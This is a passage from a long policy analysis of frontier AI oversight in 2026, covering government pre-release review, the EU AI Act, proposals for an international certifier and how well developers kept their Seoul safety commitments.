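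Developers can also decline review. The order cannot be read as creating a compulsory licence, and it does not specify what happens if the government objects to what it finds. It has no threshold for biological weapons or for AI that escapes human control, so a model that could help start a pandemic but was poor at hacking would not qualify for review.

CAISI has a smaller role in this scheme than its work on Fable might suggest. The order never mentions CAISI and gives its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), only a consulting role. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that an intelligence agency, not a civilian body such as NIST, makes the final decision on which models to cover. CAISI does have its own voluntary testing agreements with developers, and *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) reports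 that it had recently expanded them.

| Rules | Who sets the limit | Who tests | Who can block | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2 June 2026 | The NSA's director decides which models to cover; the order sets no limit for release | The government, if the developer agrees | Nobody, under the order itself | In force, but voluntary |
| US export controls, as used on Fable 5 | The Commerce Secretary, case by case | CAISI, according to Kessler | The Commerce Secretary | Lifted for Anthropic on 30 June 2026; the department claims the power to reimpose them |
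| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | The developer, under the AI Office's supervision | The developer and, with exceptions, external evaluators; the AI Office can run its own tests | The European Commission, which can restrict or recall a model | The act is binding, with enforcement powers since August 2026; the code is voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The developer, which must disclose how far it used outsiders | No agency has a veto before release | In force since January 2026 |
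| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | The developer | No agency has a veto before release | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect in January 2027 |

The European Union has the strongest published powers of review. Its AI Act binds every company that offers a powerful general-purpose model there, and following the Code of Practice is one way to show compliance. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must write a safety framework and report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office. The company must also use independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators after a proper search. Meta refused to sign the code, but the act still applies to it.

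Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw a model. But developers don't need its approval before a release, and under the EU's code of practice they still decide how much risk to accept.

The American state laws rely on disclosure. California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. The law turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but a company can comply by following a weak framework. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in carrying out the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.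 New York's act is similar but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

None of these governments has both set a limit for release and published it. The US federal government keeps its threshold for review secret, while the EU and US states leave developers to set the limit. None has yet made the public decision that Khlaaf and Myers West call for.

### The bill that the Senate blocked

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to write government review into American law on 29 September 2026, the day six companies signed the White House accord. His Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would have created an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release, compared with a maximum of 30 days in Trump's order.

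Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). The bill failed without a vote, so the result shows little about how many senators would support it.

Cruz chairs the committee that handles AI legislation and had been negotiating a separate safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Those talks had also stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quote Cruz as "frustrated" that the committee could not consider a bill until after the November election.

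### Could officials be trusted with the power?

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government when the June order arrived. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic in particular.

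The speculation may be wrong, since officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 and so were evidently worried about more than one company. But the Commerce Department had not published its order or its reasons, so an honest safety decision would look much like a political one. Critics made a similar complaint about the choice of "trusted" organisations that could use the restricted models.

A government that can stop a release can use that power to punish a company it dislikes or reward one that does it favours. This is a serious objection to a licensing law, but a weaker argument for leaving things as they are, because the Fable order showed that officials already claim that power. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Developers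 who hear this may feel pressured to take part in the voluntary scheme.

Clear criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would make political misuse harder, but not impossible. The government has just shut down Anthropic's best product, yet the company still wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

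### How much has to stay secret?

In August, the White House agreed with large developers on a framework for carrying out Trump's June order, but kept it private. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). The framework was still private on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

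Keeping a review framework secret also favours the companies that have read it, because a small company cannot easily prepare for a review whose terms it has never seen. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the framework published, and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

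It is reasonable for the government to keep its hacking tests secret, because developers could train their models to do well or badly on published tests, and attackers might learn from them. The government could still state in general terms which abilities trigger a review, what protection it then expects and how a company can challenge the result. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest a similar published rule for export controls, which would identify the technical features of concern. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also urges that reviews under the June order rest on evidence that others can verify.

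According to Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, the framework also exempts American models with open weights, which anyone can download. Openness benefits researchers and small companies, but a check before release matters most for these models because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Anthropic, by contrast, could switch Fable off because it ran on computers that the company controlled or could cut off.

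### Who would do the work, and how long would it take?

Companies have more people who understand frontier models than governments do, and can usually pay them more. Anthropic's offer of staff and computing power may ease the shortage, but it also makes the examiners depend on the company they are examining. A government would need enough experts of its own to notice when that help was biasing the review in the company's favour.

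Public testers can be useful despite the shortage. By Anthropic's account, the UK institute got further towards a universal jailbreak of Fable in a short test than bug bounty participants did in more than 1,000 hours. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's testing as voluntary but more firmly established than the American scheme. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes placing examiners inside the companies, as regulators do at large banks and nuclear power plants. These examiners could learn about a model during its development instead of starting from nothing a month before launch.

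Any review takes time, and developers lose sales while they wait. OpenAI complained that the government reviews of GPT-5.6 in June were not sustainable. The public waited 13 days for that model, from its limited release on 26 June to its general release on 9 July. Such a delay also keeps a model from people who would use it to find and fix security flaws. Reviewing a model after release can be worse, though. Fable's users lost access without warning, after some had already built it into their work.

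A fixed deadline would limit the delay caused by government review. If officials had to decide within 30 days, a developer could start the review while it finished its own tests, and much of the waiting would overlap with work it had to do anyway. This would work less well if the developer kept changing the model, because officials might approve a version that the developer never released.

Foreign competition is harder to plan for, because an American review that delays an American release cannot stop a developer in another country from putting a similar model online. When the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable, Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a non-profit, welcomed what he saw as a process for American models, and asked how the administration would treat equally dangerous Chinese models with weaker safeguards.

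## The case for a multinational certifier

A government that reviews a model answers to its own voters, but a dangerous model can harm people anywhere. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so if a disease engineered with the help of an American model spread evenly around the world, about 96 of every 100 people it killed would be in other countries. Those people would have had no say in the US decision to release the model.

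The Seoul commitments do little for those people. They single out only the developers' home governments, as sources of test results and advice on thresholds. The twenty signatories have six home governments between them. Britain isn't one of the six, even though it co-hosted the summit and Google DeepMind is based in London, because Google is headquartered in California.

The home government may also want the model to pass. A successful release brings tax revenue, investment and sometimes a military advantage, so officials can have much the same conflict of interest as the developer, though usually a milder one. Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, compared its inspections to a lift company's. If a sign said that the owner of the house had done the inspection, he said, "maybe there wouldn't be the same credibility". *International Governance of Civilian AI*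 (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) quotes him to explain why a country might want outsiders to check its developers.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

"International Governance of Civilian AI: A Jurisdictional Certification Approach" mainly proposes a body that would certify countries. This International AI Organization would judge whether a country regulates its AI developers properly, and would normally leave the developers to the national regulator. The paper's twelve authors included two Microsoft employees as well as academics. They took the design from aviation, shipping and finance. In finance, for example, the Financial Action Task Force keeps public lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering.

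The scheme has four steps:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards, which the organisation works out with national regulators and companies.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law. In the version the paper sketches, the law requires licences for large models, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
3. The organisation checks that the country has passed the laws and can enforce them, and then certifies it.
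4. Certified countries refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified ones. They can also refuse to sell those countries chips and other things that developers need.

Trager and colleagues add an optional rule that a country must put the trade restrictions into its own law before the organisation will certify it. Sanctions often fail because each government hopes another will bear the cost of imposing them. Under this rule, the restrictions would start by default, and a government would have to make a political effort to stop them.

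Suppose a developer in a certified country plans a large general-purpose model. Before training starts, the developer tells the national regulator which chips, data and methods it will use, and the data centre checks that the project has a licence. The regulator confirms that the developer trained the model on the declared chips. The developer then tests the model and finds that it gives novices substantial help with making a dangerous virus. The regulator should refuse permission to release the model until the safeguards improve.

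But the developer is the country's most valuable company, and the regulator gives in. The international organisation doesn't examine individual models, so it may not find out for some time. When it next reviews the country, it discovers that the regulator licensed a model that had failed its tests, and withdraws the country's certificate. Other members stop importing products that rely on the country's AI and stop selling it advanced chips. Every developer there suffers, including the careful ones, who now have a strong reason to demand a stricter regulator.

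The threat is meant to work in advance, since a regulator that foresaw all this might have held firm in the first place. But the scheme is a poor way to stop a particular model. The model may have been on sale for a year by the time the certificate is withdrawn, and if the developer has published the weights, no trade restriction can recall them.

The organisation would also be better at catching repeated bad decisions than a single one. Suppose the regulator decides 20 licences a year and the organisation re-examines four of them at random. (The paper doesn't specify a method.) If the regulator wrongly passed one model, the reviewers would have a 20% chance of finding it, so a government that bent the rules once, for the model it cared about most, would probably get away with it. If the regulator wrongly passed five, the reviewers would have a 72% chance of finding at least one.

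The definition of a "large model" would need constant revision too. Trager and colleagues suggested requiring a licence for models that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations in training. If methods became three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, then after three years a developer could match the abilities of a model at that threshold with one twenty-seventh of the computation, or about 3.7 × 10²² operations, which is far below the threshold.

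### Sending inspectors to the developer

An international agency could instead examine developers directly, as the IAEA inspects nuclear sites. Governments set up the IAEA in 1957 and strengthened its role with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Its inspectors make routine visits, and the agency can start a special inspection if it thinks it lacks the information to do its job. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes Robinson's proposal for an AI agency that the United Nations would convene. The United States and China would begin negotiating at once and have a first version running by 2028.

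In mid-2026, Sam Altman also named the IAEA as a model for an international AI body, along with aviation safety rules and global financial standards (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The IAEA sends inspectors to sites, whereas the aviation and financial bodies mainly check governments, so it is unclear from Altman's list which kind of body he wants.

Direct inspection by foreign inspectors would stop a home government from passing a model in private, a gap that remains when only countries are certified. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that training is not easy to hide, although sceptics object that software is. If trends continue, by 2030 the largest training runs will be 10,000 times the size of the run for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and will draw 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce.

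This reply is partly right. Inspectors could find out who was training a giant model, and perhaps on how many chips. But while a nuclear inspector can measure whether uranium has gone missing, no instrument measures whether a model is safe enough to release. The agency's staff would have to make the same judgement about acceptable risk that developers and auditors find difficult.

The nuclear system is also lenient toward the strongest countries. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA verifies declarations only from states without nuclear weapons. A similar AI agency might inspect every country except the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models. The IAEA refers violations to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto. Trager and colleagues consider that route too politicised and too slow for AI, so they would leave enforcement to national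 regulators.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) collects further doubts. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear technology, and no event has yet united governments on AI as the bombing of Hiroshima did on nuclear weapons. Several overlapping bodies may emerge instead of one agency.

### Joint tests by government institutes

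Governments have already tested AI models together on a small scale. The members of their network are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US (UK AI Security Institute, 2026). They founded it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In late 2025 they dropped "safety" from the name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

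The network has published three joint exercises. In the latest, from July 2025, the institutes tested AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led that on cyberattacks. In the part Singapore led, the institutes ran two models as agents in nine languages, used two other models to judge the agents' behaviour, and then had people assess it too.

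No model could pass or fail the exercise. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, the network's 2026 report on it, explains that the aim was to learn how to run such tests and that "test results and model capabilities are not the primary focus". That was a sensible priority when the methods were so new, but it means the exercise provides little evidence of how the institutes would behave if a company's launch depended on their findings.

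The work was also unevenly shared. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each institute did in all three exercises and found that the institutes leading an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa, and another, Trager, helped write the proposal for certifying countries.

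Kenya is the network's only African member. In the second exercise, its staff annotated and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the third, they also designed new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, something only one other institute outside the leaders did. The records don't show Kenya or Canada running a model, so poverty alone cannot explain the pattern. Adan and colleagues caution that the documents don't reveal whether either country chose its role.

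This division of labour may have affected quality. The models that judged responses in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The network has no Indian member, and the Kenyans, who could best spot mistakes in Kiswahili, did not control the scoring tools. People in Nairobi and London might use the same model, but a certificate based on such tests would offer less assurance in Nairobi.

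The three approaches differ most in the law they would need:

| Approach | What outsiders examine | Legal powers needed | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying countries | A country's laws and its regulator | Licensing laws in each country, and trade laws against uncertified countries; the organisation itself needs no treaty powers | The country loses its certificate and members restrict trade with it |
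| Direct inspection | Developers, data centres and models | An agreement that admits foreign inspectors to sites, records and unreleased models, with a right to special inspections | The agency reports a violation, to the Security Council if it follows the nuclear model |
| Joint testing | Particular models | Only consent for the present exercises; to certify, a legal right to test before release and laws that give the result force | A published report |

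### The thresholds that governments promised

Any certifier would need a limit to certify against, and governments once said they would write one. On the second day of the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They planned to decide together when a model's abilities would be too dangerous without safeguards, and aimed to have proposals ready for discussion before the Paris summit.

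The promise of shared thresholds mattered most to countries without a big developer. Of the 27 countries that made it, 22, including Chile, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, are home to none of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments. Shared thresholds would have given these countries a say in the limits that the commitments otherwise left to companies. China attended the talks but did not make the promise.

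The Paris summit did not produce the thresholds that governments had promised in Seoul, and governments did not revive the idea in the New Delhi declaration. Two and a half years after Seoul, a multinational certifier would first have to ask governments for that standard.

The United Nations has taken a different and slower approach. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed to create a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which summarises research, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can talk. The first dialogue is planned for Geneva in July 2026. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can test a model or forbid its release. In June 2026, *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) called for a separate General Assembly process on how to verify what frontier developers do.

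### Who would referee a pause?

Three leading developers said in 2026 that they could support a joint pause or slowdown. In a June statement reproduced by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". Fortune (2026) reported a further condition, that well-resourced companies "in multiple countries, agree to stop under the same conditions".

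OpenAI called for an international organisation that would make it possible to slow frontier development "when needed". In September it added that it would press for compatible international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also said he would support a pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had petitioned Washington to back an international system for slowing development.

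The Future of Life Institute noticed that none of the three companies had committed to move first. The companies also had not specified what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would adjudicate.

The lack of an adjudicator matters. Suppose three developers each promise to stop once they know that the other two have stopped. Without someone to check, none of them can know, and all three can carry on indefinitely without breaking their word. A certifier that all three trusted could confirm that they had stopped at the same moment. It would also have to decide which companies were close enough to the frontier to count, and whether a large computing job was routine research or covert training of a new model. Each developer has an interest in how the certifier answers those questions about its rivals.

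Anthropic's leadership has since put more weight on slowing down than on stopping. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed slowing the improvement of models without halting their training. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". That doesn't strictly contradict the June statement, since Anthropic could still join a pause if everyone else verifiably did, but its chief executive evidently doesn't expect or want one. A limit on the pace of improvement would probably be harder to verify than a complete stop, because the verifier would have to measure how fast models were improving as well as check who was training them.

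### Keeping secrets and keeping up

Companies and their governments worry that international staff would learn how the best models work and pass it on. Trager and colleagues leave the oversight of firms to national regulators largely for this reason. Setting standards can also reveal secrets. If a company found a way to train models with a tenth of the usual computation, the organisation would have to lower the amount of computation that requires a licence, but a country that explained why the change was needed might alert every competitor to the discovery.

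The paper's partial remedy comes from the IAEA. After the Gulf War exposed secret nuclear sites in Iraq, the agency began to consider material from national intelligence services. It limited access to a few staff, made them sign confidentiality agreements, and let governments brief the director general in private. A country could also recommend an AI standard without giving the technical reasons, but other members might then reasonably wonder whether the standard was meant to hold back their companies. Trager and colleagues admit that such procedures would not fully solve the problem.

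Secrecy works against the purpose of a multinational certifier. Foreigners want one because they distrust the developer's home government, but the less they see of a model, the more they have to trust that government. A group of allies could share more, as the paper points out, but countries outside it would have less reason to accept its verdicts.

Slowness is a weaker objection to an organisation that certifies countries than to one that inspects developers. Anthropic gave verdicts on three versions of Mythos within six months, and an inspection agency that needed foreign governments' consent for each one would soon fall behind. If the organisation certifies only countries, national regulators make the daily decisions and governments have to agree only on the standards. Trager and colleagues hoped that governments could settle the structure within six months of a summit, perhaps starting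 with a small group, but the record on shared thresholds makes that look optimistic.

### Would Washington and Beijing accept it?

Amodei ranks possible agreements between the United States and China by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Getting both countries to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder, and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself would be harder still.

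So far, the leading AI companies that have become more cautious are American. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, saw no comparable shift in China. He also quotes Amodei's warning that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them.

The U.S. government has its own reservations. It did not take part in the network's third joint exercise, and NIST (2026) promised that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. Every government does this to some extent, but an institute charged with advocating for U.S. interests would be an awkward choice to judge an American company's model on behalf of other countries.

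In a small sign of progress, the White House has taken steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed. A hotline requires little of either side, because it is used after something has gone wrong. Joint testing before release would require each country to show the other its best models or trust the other's regulator. A scheme that certified countries would be easier to accept than inspection, because no foreigner would need access to a model, but its certificates would provide less assurance for the same reason.

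If the United States stayed out, the trade penalties would be much weaker. Other members would have to choose between giving up American AI and waiving their own rule, and most would surely waive it. Trager and colleagues concede that if a few key markets left, the strict version of their scheme could unravel. The EU might keep the rule anyway, since it is a large market and already applies its AI rules to foreign developers, but a country the size of Kenya could not do so alone.

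### Countries without a frontier developer

Ryan, who writes for the Toda Peace Institute, wants the states most exposed to harm from these models to be at the centre of setting standards. Many developing countries have hospitals with little spare capacity, weakly defended infrastructure and economies that depend on a few digital platforms, so an AI-assisted epidemic or cyberattack could hit them especially hard. He thinks a coalition of rich democracies is the wrong body to judge the models. Under his proposal, a body with wider legitimacy than any coalition would have authority to certify the most dangerous systems and, where necessary, restrict them.

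Ryan takes the difficulty of verification seriously. He cites the Biological Weapons Convention, for which governments spent a decade negotiating inspections until the talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. He concludes that governments should start early on AI. But he doesn't explain how his certifying body would make a powerful country obey, and the history he cites suggests that this would be the hardest part.

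The countries leading in AI would probably want to run any multinational certifier. The IAEA reserves board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, balanced by seats for other states and civil society. They argue that powerful countries may otherwise refuse to join. Hassabis went further in July 2026, proposing a standards body led by the United States. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, compares his proposal to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers, and adds that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before release. A US-led body might test models very well, but other countries would still have no vote on how much risk to accept.

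Certification could also protect countries and companies that are already ahead. A country with no AI regulator could not get a certificate, so it might be unable to buy advanced chips or export its own AI products, and would fall further behind. Established companies can afford the paperwork for a licence more easily than newcomers can. David Sacks made a related accusation against the American companies that called for a slowdown in September. He wrote that if they waited for the government instead of slowing down on their own, it would show that their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

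To help poorer countries, Trager and colleagues propose that the organisation monitor companies for any state that asks, which would spare that state the cost of building a regulator. The licensing rules would also exempt smaller models. Aviation offers an encouraging precedent. After an international audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff.

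But a country that borrows inspectors can get a model certified without becoming much more able to question the certificate. Adan and colleagues draw this distinction from twelve African AI testing projects. African researchers often supplied data, languages or test questions while others controlled the computers and access to the models. Designing the test was never enough on its own to give the researchers more than partial independence. None of the five projects that benchmarked models' abilities recorded any pre-release access, so their findings came too late to influence the decision to release.

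They think more money on the same terms would not fix this. They want every institute in a joint test to have direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the work, and be free to analyse and publish its results. Some of this need not cost much. Sunbird AI in Uganda, one of the two projects they rated most independent, used about 20 hours of processor time for a study of speech recognition. Testing a frontier model for help with weapons would take far more money and expertise, but testing whether a model helps fraudsters who work in Kiswahili might not. Kenya's institute has already written the tasks for the fraud test.

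## Whether companies have kept their promises

Checks by auditors, government reviewers and foreign inspectors would all take time and money, and there is less reason for them if developers keep their promises anyway. Two and a half years after the Seoul summit, the companies have enough of a record to check. Most of their promises had no deadline. The exception was a promise by each signatory to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025.

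### Who published a framework

Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a frontier AI safety policy by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. METR counted Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI among those that had. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of these documents, names six signatories that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two are borderline cases. IBM summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a safety framework only for AI that runs on the user's device.

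Nine of the eleven American signatories published a framework, but only three of the other nine did (Cohere, G42 and Naver). Zhang and colleagues point out that none of the three Chinese signatories had published one.

The count has probably changed little since December. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and Mistral still had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. The institute didn't examine the other six companies, so one or two of them may have published frameworks.

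Some of the missing companies could argue that they don't need a framework because they don't build frontier models. That would be harder for Z.ai and Mistral to argue, because the institute chose companies for its study largely on the strength of their models. Mistral has also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which says it must give the AI Office a safety framework, so the office may have one that Mistral hasn't made public.

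### What the frameworks commit anyone to

A company could meet the Paris deadline by publishing a document that contained no commitments, so the contents of the frameworks matter more than how many were published. Of the twelve frameworks in METR's December survey, nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had conditions for halting both, and Cohere had conditions for neither. At Seoul, all twenty companies had promised, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy" a model they could not make safe enough. At the end of 2025, six of the twenty had a published procedure covering both parts of that promise.

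Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, examined the same twelve documents much more closely in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria based on principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it treats them and who is in charge.

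A framework scores 0% on a subject it never mentions and 100% if it handles the subject as well as anyone could. Firm promises score higher than loose ones. On outside review, for example, G42 scored 90% because it promised yearly external audits of its compliance and outside advice on its assessments. Anthropic scored 75% because its promised reviews covered procedure but not whether the safeguards worked. Google DeepMind and Meta each scored 10% for saying they might involve outside experts.

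Total scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42 with 24%, and Cohere came last with 8%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and nine scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet. All twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, so the auditors that six of the signatories are now hiring may not be free to report what they find.

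Stelling and colleagues accept that companies may score low against nuclear industry standards only because AI risk management is young. A more telling figure is 54%, the score a hypothetical company would get by copying the best existing framework on each criterion. A typical signatory could triple its score by adopting only promises that AI companies have already made in public.

A company can copy another company's promise more easily than it can keep it. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score came from a company outside the five leading developers. Companies with weaker models may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

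The study's main limitation is that it scores companies' documents rather than their conduct. A company that promises a lot and does little therefore scores higher than one that is careful in private but vague in public. The scores also depend more on whether a promise exists than on whether it is a good one, so a company could set its thresholds far too high and still score well.

The choice of method affects the ranking too. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, a project that also considers research and other safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which is a reason for some caution about G42's third place. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, not the major revision of February 2026.

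### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. For the Summer 2026 edition, staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, from current harms to plans for controlling much more capable AI. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. The panel included Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, lead author on the proposal to certify countries.

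No company got an overall grade above a C+. On a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI failed. On safety frameworks alone, Anthropic got the best grade, a B-, and xAI got a D.

In the survey and grading sheets, the institute recorded the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still being implemented two years after Seoul. It listed Anthropic's and Meta's as "substantially implemented", meaning that most of the policies and safeguards were in operation. For Anthropic's rating, it cites the company's own survey response. The institute says it cannot verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. The index's ratings on implementation therefore partly reflect the companies' assessments of themselves.

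The index partly measures how far companies share the institute's own policy priorities. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Endorsing the statement has little to do with keeping the promises made at Seoul. A company can keep all of those promises and still disagree with the statement, and Z.ai's chief executive signed it while the company had no published framework. This is only one indicator, however, and the outside panel did the grading.

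### An earlier set of promises

The closest thing to a systematic check of companies' conduct covers the voluntary commitments they made to the White House from 2023 onwards. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. Ten of the sixteen also signed the Seoul commitments.

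The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For instance, the promise to empower "trust and safety teams" became one indicator. A company passed if it had published evidence that it had such a team and had given it either adequate resources or real authority. Only Google and Inflection passed. Two researchers scored each company independently, agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

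The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The ten companies that also signed at Seoul averaged a little over 60%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that joined that September averaged 45%.

Companies tended to do best on promises that were easy to keep. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which also helps promote the models. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-made audio and images, but half of the companies made no audio or image models and passed automatically. The lowest average, 17%, was for protecting model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public safety information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

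A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public proof that a company kept a promise, but the company may still have kept it. Companies have good reasons to keep secret how they protect their model weights, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. In other respects, the scoring was generous. Meta passed on protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024, and they could not tell which companies would have behaved the same way without signing.

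The table shows the three sets of scores for the Seoul signatories. The columns use different standards, so only comparisons within a column are very informative.

| Signatory | Framework published by December 2025 | Score for the framework | AI Safety Index, 2026 (out of 4.3) | White House commitments, to end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | 2.66 | 80% |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | 2.28 | 83% |
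| G42 | Yes | 24% | – | – |
| Meta | Yes | 21% | 1.32 | 67% |
| Google | Yes | 20% | 2.01 | 77% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 18% | – | 73% |
| Amazon | Yes | 18% | – | 67% |
| xAI | Yes | 16% | 0.65 | – |
| Nvidia | Yes | 16% | – | 50% |
| Magic | Yes | 11% | – | – |
| Naver | Yes | 10% | – | – |
| Cohere | Yes | 8% | – | 43% |
| IBM | Summary of existing practices | – | – | 53% |
| Samsung | For on-device AI only | – | – | – |
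| Inflection AI | No | – | – | 37% |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | No | – | 0.88 | – |
| Mistral AI | No | – | 0.33 | – |
| 01.AI, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute | No | – | – | – |

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Averages can hide how companies behave when they rush to release a product. On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said beat rival models on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Within days, it had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users without publishing a safety report.

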